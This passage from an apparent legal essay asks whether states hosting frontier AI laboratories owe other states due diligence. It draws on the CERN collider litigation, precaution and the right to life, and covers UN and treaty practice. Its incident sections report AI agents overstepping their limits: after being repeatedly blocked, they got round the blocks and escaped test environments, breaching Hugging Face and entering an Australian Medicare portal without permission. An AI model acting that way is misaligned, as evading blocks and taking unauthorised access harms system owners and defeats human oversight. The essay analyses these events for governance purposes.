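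Sulyok also argues that states could vary the duty among themselves by treaty, but could not take away the rights of states that have not agreed to the treaty. If the current talks between the United States and China produced lax common standards for AI laboratories, both would still owe the customary duty to all other states. States could try to change the custom itself, but that requires general practice, including that of the states whose interests are specially affected. Sulyok agrees with Judge Christopher Weeramantry, who dissented in the 1996 nuclear weapons case, that specially affected states include the likely victims as well as the states that own the technology.

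### Whether the harm is foreseeable

A state must guard only against risks that a properly informed observer knew of or should have known of. In the climate case, this knowledge was easy to establish because governments had approved the summaries of the scientific reports on which the Court relied. The evidence on AI varies with the type of harm.

Intrusion by AI agents is now plainly foreseeable, so a host government could no longer plead surprise, as it might have at the start of the year. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Its agents then breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September, the company disclosed six more cases and a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and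 Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October it had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

Loss of control on a catastrophic scale is harder to classify. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities needed for it. In the incidents since then, agents got round obstacles that people had put in their way, which is one element of such a disaster, but people regained control each time.

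Surveys of experts provide some evidence of the risk, but weaker evidence than people who quote them tend to assume. In one from 2022, more than a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But researchers who say this could happen may still think it very unlikely. Their judgment is also hard to check, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to compare it with, as climate scientists can compare their models with measured temperatures.

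A warning from a large part of the relevant profession, supported by experiments and incidents, seems a plausible enough indication of danger for the precautionary approach, which does not require the kind of evidence that exists for climate change. A host state would reply that the catastrophe itself remains theoretical. German judges had to decide how much weight to give a theoretical risk in a case about a particle accelerator.

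### The complaint against CERN's collider

CERN, the European organisation for nuclear research near Geneva, built its Large Hadron Collider to collide protons at higher energies than any laboratory had reached. According to one theory of gravity, the collisions might create tiny black holes. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres away, feared that these would grow and destroy the Earth in less than five years. She asked the German courts to make her government press CERN to limit the energy of the experiments to a level that older machines had already used.

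Her attempt was one of several. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reports that the European Court of Human Rights refused to block the collider before it started, but had yet to rule on the claim that the experiment violated the right to life. In February 2010 Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), refused to hear the woman's complaint because she had not shown that the danger existed. The court said she had been "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", as translated in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010).

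The reasoning is more favourable to people who fear AI than the result suggests. The judges accepted that a danger known only from theory can oblige a state to act. The greater the possible harm, they said, the less probable it needs to be. A scientific project may risk an apocalyptic event only if that event is practically impossible according to current science and technology. If experts are seriously discussing such an event, or cannot entirely rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state itself takes part in the project, it must refrain from doing so.

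The complaint failed because it did not reach that standard. Most physicists thought the feared chain of events impossible, and the minority claimed only that nobody had disproved it. Cosmic rays had long been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere with no ill effects. Some of the woman's supporting theories were unpublished. The judges refused to lower the requirement to account for the size of the alleged harm, because anyone could then stop any experiment by predicting the end of the world. They contrasted her case with earlier nuclear power cases, in which nobody disputed that radioactivity kills and the parties argued over whether engineers could contain it.

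They also left the scientific judgment to the government, which had assessed the risk and consulted the experts. A higher administrative court in Münster later ruled the same way. It relied on CERN's own safety reports of 2003 and 2008, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

Frontier AI lies somewhere between the collider and the nuclear power station. The argument from cosmic rays has no equivalent for AI, because powerful AI systems have not existed in nature for billions of years. The loss-of-control scenarios are in the published literature, researchers test parts of them, and many of those giving the warnings are leading figures in the field. A complaint about loss of control would therefore probably get past the stage at which the collider case ended. It might still fail at the next stage, because the judges would ask whether the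 government had made a responsible assessment and would not substitute their own. A host state would be in a fairly strong position if it had studied the danger seriously before deciding to go on, and in a weak one if it had never studied it.

The decision has limited authority abroad. It concerns what Germany owes to people who hold rights under its constitution, and the judges left open whether Germany must protect them against an international organisation to which it belongs. The judges also required that an apocalypse be practically impossible, which is stricter than anything the International Court of Justice has said about due diligence. If international law set the same standard, host states might have to stop some research altogether.

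### From precaution and the right to life to a duty to regulate

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) derives a duty to regulate against human extinction from the precautionary principle and the human right to life, so its argument does not depend on whether the no-harm rule covers AI.

Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but according to the paper they generally accept that the risk is not zero. That alone is too weak a basis for the argument, because nobody could rule out a risk from the collider either. The argument also needs the paper's stronger claim that many leading experts are worried for reasons they can explain.

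Druzin and colleagues then argue that precaution is a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment. They point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and to a World Trade Organization agreement that lets governments provisionally restrict food imports when the science is incomplete. They add that the Stockholm and Rio declarations justified protecting the environment by its value to human beings. On this view, it would be odd to take precautions to protect a river because people drink from it, but none against something that might kill those people directly.

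The argument from precaution is the weakest part of the case, as the paper's own footnotes show. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Appellate Body said that precaution, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as a general or customary principle. Arie Trouwborst, whom the paper cites, thinks that general international law confines it to the environment. The International Court of Justice has since made precaution part of due diligence, but only for environmental harm. The treaties on food and chemicals show that states can agree to be cautious in other fields, but they do not establish a duty of precaution where no agreement exists.

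Precaution must also require action, not merely justify it. The Rio Declaration's mandatory wording gives some support to this reading. The European Court of Human Rights relied on the precautionary principle when it held Romania responsible for failing to assess an industrial danger and inform the public. Druzin and colleagues would go further by making AI developers prove their products safe before selling them, but they concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support. The more modest version, in which precaution justifies restrictions, has stronger legal authority and some practical value. If a host state limited exports of a risky model and a trading partner objected, the host state could rely on respected minority opinion among scientists, as the WTO Appellate Body allowed in a dispute over asbestos.

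Unlike precaution, the right to life imposes a binding obligation that institutions monitor. Human rights law mostly binds states rather than companies, but it requires states to protect people from dangers created by private actors. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect life in cases about a rubbish tip and a reservoir near people's homes, and it requires states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2019 that a state must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life and may be in breach even if nobody dies.

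These authorities give more support to a duty to regulate known hazards than to a duty to regulate speculative ones. Rubbish tips had exploded and reservoirs had flooded before. In older cases the European Court required a real and immediate risk, and in 1997 it rejected a complaint about a Swiss nuclear power station because the neighbours had not shown specific and imminent danger to themselves. The paper also cites the Committee's 2022 decision on islanders threatened by the sea. The Committee considered the next 10 to 15 years but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands.

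#### How far human rights reach beyond borders

Druzin and colleagues argue that the host state also owes this protection to people abroad. They rely chiefly on a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people outside its territory if the activity that caused it began inside. They think this principle "clearly" covers AI.

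It is unclear whether a state's human rights duties extend to people abroad who are harmed by AI research it hosts. The Inter-American Court's broader view came in an advisory opinion about the environment. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in April 2024 in *Duarte Agostinho*, where six young people in Portugal had sued their own state and 32 others over climate change. It held that the other states did not have jurisdiction over people in Portugal merely because their emissions affected them. The duty would also be hard to apply to the two main host states. The United States has long maintained that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not bind it outside its territory, and China signed the treaty but never ratified it. A complainant against China would have to rely on the right to life under customary international law, where the same doubts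 about its reach apply.

Whether a host state must protect the right to life of people abroad matters less for extinction, because a disaster that killed everyone would also kill the state's own population. The state certainly has a duty to protect that population's right to life, and measures that did so would protect everyone else. This argument is much less useful for harm that falls only abroad, such as a blackout in a foreign city, because a complaining state would still need the no-harm rule.

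Opponents say that regulation gives up certain benefits to avoid a speculative harm. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, would wait until regulators know more. Waiting is sensible if the danger will become clear in time to act, but the two sides disagree about whether it will. Druzin and colleagues answer by citing Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle who nevertheless accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He would still have governments choose the cheapest effective measures. The argument therefore supports a duty to do something about extinction risk, but Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to others.

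### Care as a continuous task

Sayapin's proposal for continuous risk management suggests one form the duty could take. Permanent institutions would look for dangers throughout a technology's development. After an accident, a court would ask who was to blame and also whether sufficient structures were in place before the danger became acute. States would also have to share information about risks, adopt common standards for reporting on advanced AI, and jointly supervise the most dangerous fields.

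The law already requires due diligence to continue after a project opens. Costa Rica could have assessed its road once, before building it, because a road stays much the same. But a laboratory can discover partway through a project that its model has acquired an ability nobody planned. An assessment made before training would miss that ability, so the host state would need further assessments during training and before the laboratory gives the model access to the internet.

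No customary rule requires a state to accept joint supervision of its laboratories with foreign officials, and *Lake Lanoux* is authority against giving those officials a veto. Sayapin openly says he wants the law to change.

### The Medicare breach

The events of June 2026 allow a more concrete test of the duty. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's researchers set an internal model to investigate public spending on medicine. After being blocked repeatedly, the model found a way round the blocks and, without permission, entered parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server.

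Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. The model involved lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours after it was sent, and the news reached the prime minister's office after nine days.

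Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes Australia's deputy prime minister describing the effect of the breach as "relatively minor". The files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. On those facts, the harm was probably not significant in the legal sense. Australia had to pay for an investigation, but the Trail tribunal refused to award the United States that kind of cost. A claim that the United States failed to prevent significant harm would therefore be weak.

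A claim about risk would be better, because the same behaviour in a hospital's control system could have killed someone. That claim would depend on what the American government knew, controlled and owed.

The published record does not help Australia show that the United States knew about the breach. From the breach until 14 September, the timeline includes OpenAI and Australian officials but nobody from the American government. Australia could argue that the United States ought to have known that laboratories were testing agents on the open internet with few safeguards. That is plausible for a government with its own AI testing institute, but the argument is weaker for June than for the autumn, by which time OpenAI had disclosed a series of similar incidents.

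Control is easier to show. OpenAI is an American company subject to American law, so the government could have required it to contain its agents during tests and to report quickly any that escaped. That is true even though the United States did not direct the model and OpenAI's conduct is not the state's own.

The strongest complaint concerns the regulation the United States owed. A state cannot warn the victim of a breach it does not know about, but its ignorance may result from its own failure to require laboratories to report breaches. Under the environmental version of the duty, which demands a working system of supervision, that omission could itself be a failure of diligence. Under the narrower cyber version, the United States would have had to act only once somebody told it about the breach.

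Australia did not publicly frame the matter this way. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised both the delay and the use of a public mailbox, and set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether anyone had committed an offence under Australian law. That is a natural way for an ally to treat a small incident. But the episode adds little to customary law, because a government that complains to a company is not accusing the company's state of breaking international law.

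### The cryptography disclosure

The second case is almost the reverse, since the host government knew before anyone else outside the laboratories. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had told the American government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

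Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to those standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that the United States had also briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

The United States therefore had both knowledge and considerable influence. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptographic research and confine further work to a small team, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings. A government that can make such a request about one line of research would struggle to claim it has no means of supervising the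 rest.

The harm the research might cause is harder to identify. The models did not create the weaknesses, which were already in the mathematics, and an attacker would have to exploit them before anyone suffered. A host state could argue that finding a flaw serves everyone who relies on the flawed system, which is true if the finder helps them repair it. But the discovery also makes a new attack possible, at least for whoever holds the methods, so the laboratories' security concerns every state that uses the same algorithms.

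The main obligation here, set out in the 2001 articles, is to warn other states, in general terms if the details must stay secret. The public statement roughly does this by informing foreign governments that some current cryptography is weaker than they thought and that a safe replacement exists, which is enough for them to start changing their systems. If the details were sent to more than 190 governments, they would probably reach someone willing to exploit them.

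The order in which governments were told is more open to criticism. The United States learned first, Britain received a briefing, and most other governments apparently found out from a public announcement. Some delay is reasonable while experts check a result, and a few days' head start for American networks would be hard to condemn when the threat is not immediate. The legal position would change if a host government withheld notice from other states to read their communications. The National Security Agency both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, so other governments have reason to ask how long it knew. Nothing published so far shows that it misused the time.

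The episode also does not prove that a diligent state must stop such research. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* for careful disclosure and against slowing down, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If a less scrupulous group is likely to find the same weakness next year, a pause by the current researchers would protect people only briefly. This argument is convincing for defects that can be repaired, but it would not justify research into a danger for which no defence exists.

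### What a diligent host state would do

A diligent government would first find out who is doing the research. It would require developers to register training projects above a certain size, as it already licenses those who handle dangerous pathogens. Each developer would assess the risk to other countries before training, and again when the model's abilities changed or it gained access to the internet. A public body with its own experts would check the results. These steps have the strongest support in current law, because the duties to identify and assess risky activities are the most firmly established parts of the duty of prevention.

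The government would also set conditions for the most dangerous work. The Medicare breach suggests that one condition should bar laboratories from giving agents without normal safeguards access to other people's computers. Another should require laboratories to secure model weights, because the theft of a model could do more damage than most experiments. Officials would need the power to inspect laboratories and suspend projects. Customary international law may not require states to make laboratories seek prior permission, but such a requirement would make most sense for experiments whose failure nobody could reverse.

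Laboratories would report serious incidents within days, and the government would warn the affected state through an office staffed around the clock. Australia's experience with its public mailbox shows that the receiving state needs such an office too. The host would not have to close its laboratories, but due diligence might require it to halt a project if it concluded that no available safeguard could reduce the risk of a catastrophe to a tolerable level. A court would probably leave that judgment to the host unless the host had made it carelessly.

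Existing rules cover parts of this duty. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reported that some lawyers think this exemption prevents the Commission from acting on the agents' escapes from testing.

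American rules have moved back and forth. Druzin and colleagues recount that President Trump's administration revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and that in September 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to have the means to shut a model down fully before they began training it. A year later California enacted a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It therefore covers activity inside the laboratory, which the European Act mostly does not. But its definition of an incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it might not cover an intrusion like the one in Australia. The reports also go to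 Californian officials rather than to the state whose system an agent has entered.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not organisations that develop models without offering them to that public. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards would have to cover training and internal testing.

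A host state accused of neglect could point out that its competitors also leave much of this research unregulated. Courts consider comparable practice when they judge diligence, but the *Alabama* arbitrators did not accept ordinary care as an excuse for inadequate laws.

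## The case for treating frontier AI research as a domestic matter

A host government can also reply that its decisions about frontier AI are not other states' business. The American delegation took roughly that position at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Its head, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that countries should not sacrifice "national self-determination" to international efforts. The speech was political, but a lawyer for the host state could turn it into a serious legal argument.

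### The host state's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The research takes place on the host state's territory, and the people and companies doing it are subject to its laws.
2. A state may do anything that international law does not forbid.
3. No state has accepted a binding limit on how capable an AI system may be.
4. Frontier AI research is therefore a matter of domestic jurisdiction, and other states have no legal claim about it.

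The *Lotus* case of 1927 is the usual authority for the principle that a state may do what international law does not forbid. On 2 August 1926, the French ship *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. Turkish police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. France argued that Turkey could not try him unless a rule of international law gave it jurisdiction, and Turkey replied that it could try him unless a rule forbade it.

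The Permanent Court of International Justice agreed with Turkey. It reasoned that the rules binding states come from their own free will and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". On this view, a host state may allow AI research unless a state that objects can identify a rule that forbids it.

The Nicaragua judgment supports the premise about consent. The International Court of Justice (1986) refused to examine a US complaint that Nicaragua was building up excessive armed forces, because no rules limit a state's armaments except those it has accepted "by treaty or otherwise". A host state can argue that if other governments have no legal complaint about its armaments without such a rule, they can hardly have one about its AI research.

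A state can make a similar argument from the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The court acknowledged that nuclear weapons could destroy all civilisation but held, by eleven votes to three, that neither treaties nor custom contained a "comprehensive and universal prohibition" of their threat or use. It also observed that states need no specific authorisation to use a weapon, and that a weapon becomes unlawful when states prohibit it. If international law does not completely ban the use of nuclear weapons, a court is unlikely to find that it bans research into a technology that might prove as dangerous.

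Practical reasons also favour leaving the choice to the host. A government answers to its own population for the results, and different national rules let countries learn from one another's mistakes. Kratsios added that centralised control in the name of safety could make AI a tool of tyranny, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and leaves developing countries behind. A host can argue that it has strong reason to be careful because its own people live nearest to the laboratories.

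### Where the argument falls short

Conducting the research on the host's soil does not make its effects domestic, as Canada found in the Trail smelter dispute. The *Lotus* judgment is also poor support for an argument from location. Demons was on a French ship when he allegedly made his mistake, and France argued that only a ship's flag state could prosecute what happened on board. The Court allowed the Turkish prosecution because the deaths had occurred on the Turkish ship, which it treated as Turkish territory for this purpose. It knew of no rule requiring states to consider only the offender's location. The case concerned a state's power to prosecute, so it does not prove that the host owes anyone a duty of care, but it does show that an act can legally concern the state where its effects are felt.

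Kratsios's own figures also make American AI look less domestic. He said that a billion people use the leading American platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. A host could say that research is different from these products, but the products come out of the research. The host's interest in its own safety does protect against some dangers, but only weakly against a worldwide disaster. Roughly four in five people live outside the United States and China, so most of the victims would have had no influence over either government.

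The *Lotus* principle helps the host state by requiring objecting states to identify a rule against its conduct, but it does not show that no such rule exists. Its authority is also weaker than its fame suggests. The judges in *Lotus* divided equally, and the Court's president, Max Huber, cast the deciding vote. States later reversed the result for collisions at sea by treaty. Several governments relied on the principle in the nuclear weapons case, but the International Court of Justice saw no need to decide whether they were right, because the nuclear-armed states appearing before it did not dispute that international law restricted them. A state that hosts AI laboratories would be in a similar position unless it denied the no-harm rule altogether, which governments very rarely do.

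A state that is free to develop a technology is not therefore free to endanger other states with it. The same 1996 opinion that found no complete ban on nuclear weapons held unanimously that any use of them must comply with the law of armed conflict. The judges also held, on the president's casting vote after a seven-to-seven split, that their use would "generally be contrary" to that law. The absence of a specific ban left the general rules in force. General rules also apply in peacetime, as the International Law Commission's example of stored weapons shows. Under the Nicaragua judgment, a state may stockpile as many shells as it likes, but under the Commission's articles it must take care that they do not explode near a neighbour's town.

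A host that regards leadership in AI as vital to its security might rely on another passage in the 1996 opinion. The judges could not say whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. Because the judges were considering the use of force, and left even that question open, the passage gives little support to a right to expose other countries to danger in peacetime because a competitor might otherwise get ahead.

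The claim that no state has accepted a binding limit on AI capability is correct for treaties. The essay *Global Minds, Local Governance* describes non-binding principles and regional rules but no comprehensive treaty, and nothing in the later record limits capability. But a state can be bound without a treaty. The *Nicaragua* judgment refers to rules accepted "by treaty or otherwise", and the *Lotus* judgment counts generally accepted usage as an expression of states' will. The judges in *Nicaragua* also said that domestic policy is a state's exclusive concern only if it violates no international obligation. The premise therefore supports the conclusion that international law does not limit how capable a model may be, but the host also needs to show that a state owes no care over the risks of building it.

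### The legal and political tests applied to AI

Legally, a matter is domestic if the state has no international obligation on the point in dispute, so whether AI counts as a domestic matter depends on what the complaint is about.

Suppose a state without laboratories demands that the host state ban every model above a certain size. It can cite no treaty or customary rule on size, so the host can properly answer that the decision is its own. The host can give the same answer if the other state complains that it subsidises its laboratories, or that their products will put foreign translators out of work.

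If the complaining state asks what the host did to keep experimental agents out of foreign hospital networks, it can cite the duty not to knowingly allow harmful use of one's territory. If the agents might sabotage a chemical plant, it can also cite the duty to prevent environmental damage. Whether customary law covers all such harms is disputed, but the complaining state doesn't have to win that argument to show that the matter isn't purely domestic. The Permanent Court's 1923 standard required only plausible legal grounds, and these duties probably meet it. The host could still win the case, but only by arguing about what its duties were and whether it met them.

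On this test, frontier AI research as a whole is neither domestic nor international. A government claims too much if it invokes domestic jurisdiction over the whole field or treats every decision of a foreign laboratory as a possible breach of international law.

The political test, whether a matter is of international concern, is easier to meet. Governments have discussed AI in the General Assembly and the Security Council, and the leaders of the two main host states have discussed its dangers with each other. However, Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that Kratsios told a Security Council session in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI globally.

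General concern about AI does not authorise the UN to do whatever a majority wants. Verdross took a middle position on human rights, under which the UN could make recommendations and states could ignore them. This describes the present situation with AI fairly well. The General Assembly can commission studies and urge all states to test dangerous models. If it told a particular government to close a particular laboratory, that government would have a much stronger case for invoking Article 2(7).

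The domestic jurisdiction argument therefore gives a state only a weak reason to refuse to discuss its AI research, but a stronger one to refuse outside instructions about it.

### What states have done about AI since 2024

A specific customary rule on AI research would need general practice and *opinio juris*, and the host state can fairly ask for evidence of both. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice explained how to look for *opinio juris* in General Assembly resolutions. Resolutions do not bind states, but their content and the conditions of their adoption may show what states believe the law to be. The Court examined decades of resolutions calling the use of nuclear weapons illegal. It found that they were a "clear sign of deep concern" but did not establish *opinio juris*, because several had drawn substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions.

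#### General Assembly resolutions

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus on 21 March 2024, according to 王's *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议* (2026). The United States led the effort, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Adoption without a vote is the best possible condition for finding *opinio juris*, but the resolution's content does not support that finding. It covers only civilian AI and mostly encourages states to act rather than requiring them to. Its firmest passage calls on them to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, which concerns use rather than research. A government could support the whole text without believing that it owed other states any duty over its laboratories.

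The Assembly later set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Neither body can impose an obligation, because the panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion. UN Secretary-General António Guterres hopes the panel will "make human control a technical reality" (Daily Tribune, 2026). If the panel's assessments become widely accepted, they could still matter legally, because a host state could no longer say that a danger they described was unforeseeable. The climate panel's reports had that effect in the 2025 opinion.

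In November 2026 the consensus broke down. Russia proposed a resolution in support of the panel and the Dialogue, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). A committee of the Assembly approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Fewer than half of the states that took part voted in favour, so by the standard of 1996 the vote is very poor evidence of a shared legal belief. It is not good evidence for the host state's argument either, because a state can oppose a Russian draft without opposing international rules, and the European Union has binding AI rules of its own.

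#### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, wrote the only treaty in this group. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* opened for signature in September 2024 and is also open to some states outside Europe. Unlike the resolutions, it legally binds the states that ratify it. The United States signed it under President Biden, but a signature alone does not oblige a state to carry out a treaty's terms.

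The convention's exclusions matter more here than its duties. It does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. A host state can cite this last exclusion as evidence that governments deliberately left research out when they negotiated a binding text on AI.

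This exclusion is the best treaty evidence for the host, but it does not cover testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory experimenting on an isolated computer falls outside the convention, but one that tests an unfinished agent on a public health system might not. Foreign governments worry about tests like the second, which reach other people. The exclusion also limits only this convention and, like the climate treaties, does not release anyone from customary duties.

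#### The United States and China

The United States has been the most consistent defender of the domestic view since 2025. Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the UN in September 2025 (Axios, 2025) and repeated the point in New Delhi. President Trump again opposed global AI rules at an Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, while President Xi Jinping asked for co-ordination on safety and for AI to remain under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

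These statements could help the United States claim to be a persistent objector if a new rule on AI is forming, but they are less useful against an existing rule. Kratsios objected to international bodies controlling AI. He did not say that a state may let its laboratories harm other countries, and a government can oppose a world AI agency while accepting that it must control dangerous experiments.

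American policy also contains evidence for the other side. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, points out that the Biden administration placed the weights of advanced models under export control because it judged this necessary for national security. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, but it still restricts exports of advanced chips so that China cannot use them for frontier models. A government that considers another country's AI a danger to its own people will struggle to argue that its own AI cannot endanger anyone else. Export controls are not a legal admission of that danger, because states restrict exports for many reasons, but they do make it harder to believe that AI development is a purely internal affair.

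The two governments have also begun to treat some AI dangers as a shared problem. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A state can be bound by an oral commitment if it intended to be, as France was by its promises on nuclear testing, but Bessent's account in a television interview is weak evidence that either state intended this. The channel is better evidence of state practice, since it shows that each state wants to hear about AI accidents in the other, though it offers nothing to other states that an accident might affect.

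#### National laws

National rules are converging faster than international ones. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) lists laws, standards and drafts from South Korea, China, the European Union and several American states that single out the most capable models, often by the amount of computing used to train them, with about 10²⁶ operations as a common reference point. Many also call for tests before release and quick reports of serious incidents. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a scheme under which developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release.

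The article calls this convergence, which fairly describes what officials worry about. The claim is less convincing as evidence of common rules, because the article counts a discussion draft in Congress and a framework written by one company. The American scheme is voluntary and expressly rejects compulsory licensing. Kurosaki also cautions that domestic legislation is not itself *opinio juris*. A parliament can require tests to protect its own citizens without accepting that it owes those tests to foreigners. The laws could still matter in a dispute over due diligence, where a court may compare a host state's precautions with those that other states consider normal.

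The host state is right that this practice does not establish a customary rule specific to AI research. But to complete its argument, it must also show that governments consider such research exempt from the general rules they already accept, and this practice does not show that.

### Nuclear power before and after Chernobyl

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for a dangerous technology that states developed for themselves and later had to discuss with their neighbours. Kratsios used it as a warning, calling it a source of abundance that countries had "abandoned and left unrealized" for decades. The legal history suggests that international rules affected nuclear power differently than his warning implies.

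Before 1986, reactor safety was almost entirely a national affair. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspected many countries' nuclear material to check that nobody was diverting it to weapons. But its reactor safety standards were mostly recommendations, and no general treaty required a government to warn its neighbours of an accident.

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. By then, people across much of Europe had gone two days without information that would have helped them protect themselves, for example by keeping children from drinking contaminated milk.

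Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* that September. It requires a state to tell other states that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where, and to do so "forthwith". The duty applies when an accident has caused, or may cause, a cross-border release of radioactive material that could affect another state's safety. A second convention, adopted the same day, covers assistance after an accident. Neither obliges a state to build safer reactors. The notification convention allows states to report accidents with nuclear weapons but does not require it.

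Rules on safety itself came eight years later, in the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* of 1994, which covers civil nuclear power stations on land. Each party must have a system of licensing and inspection and a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear energy. It must report regularly to meetings where the other parties review its performance. If it plans a new power station, it must consult neighbouring parties that the station is likely to affect and, on request, give them enough information to judge the danger. But foreign governments have no veto, and the preamble reaffirms that responsibility for nuclear safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the installation.

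Each state still decided for itself whether to have nuclear power. After Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum and their government closed its plants, while France continued to get most of its electricity from reactors. Austria, which has no nuclear power stations, objected to the Czech plant at Temelín near its border. In 2000 the two governments agreed on safety measures and exchanges of information, and the plant went into operation. Ukraine kept other reactors at Chernobyl running until 2000 and closed the last one after Western governments had promised financial help. Where nuclear power declined, national decisions contributed more than these treaties did, which weakens Kratsios's comparison.

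A state that hosts AI laboratories can argue that governments would not have needed the 1986 Notification Convention if custom had already required a warning, so it has no duty to warn of AI accidents until a treaty creates one. A complaining state can reply that Albania had a duty to warn ships of mines in 1946 without any special treaty, and that the governments of 1986 wanted fixed procedures for a duty they already had in general terms. The complaining state's reading fits the case law better, but the host's has some support in what governments did, since none brought a claim against the Soviet Union for its silence about Chernobyl.

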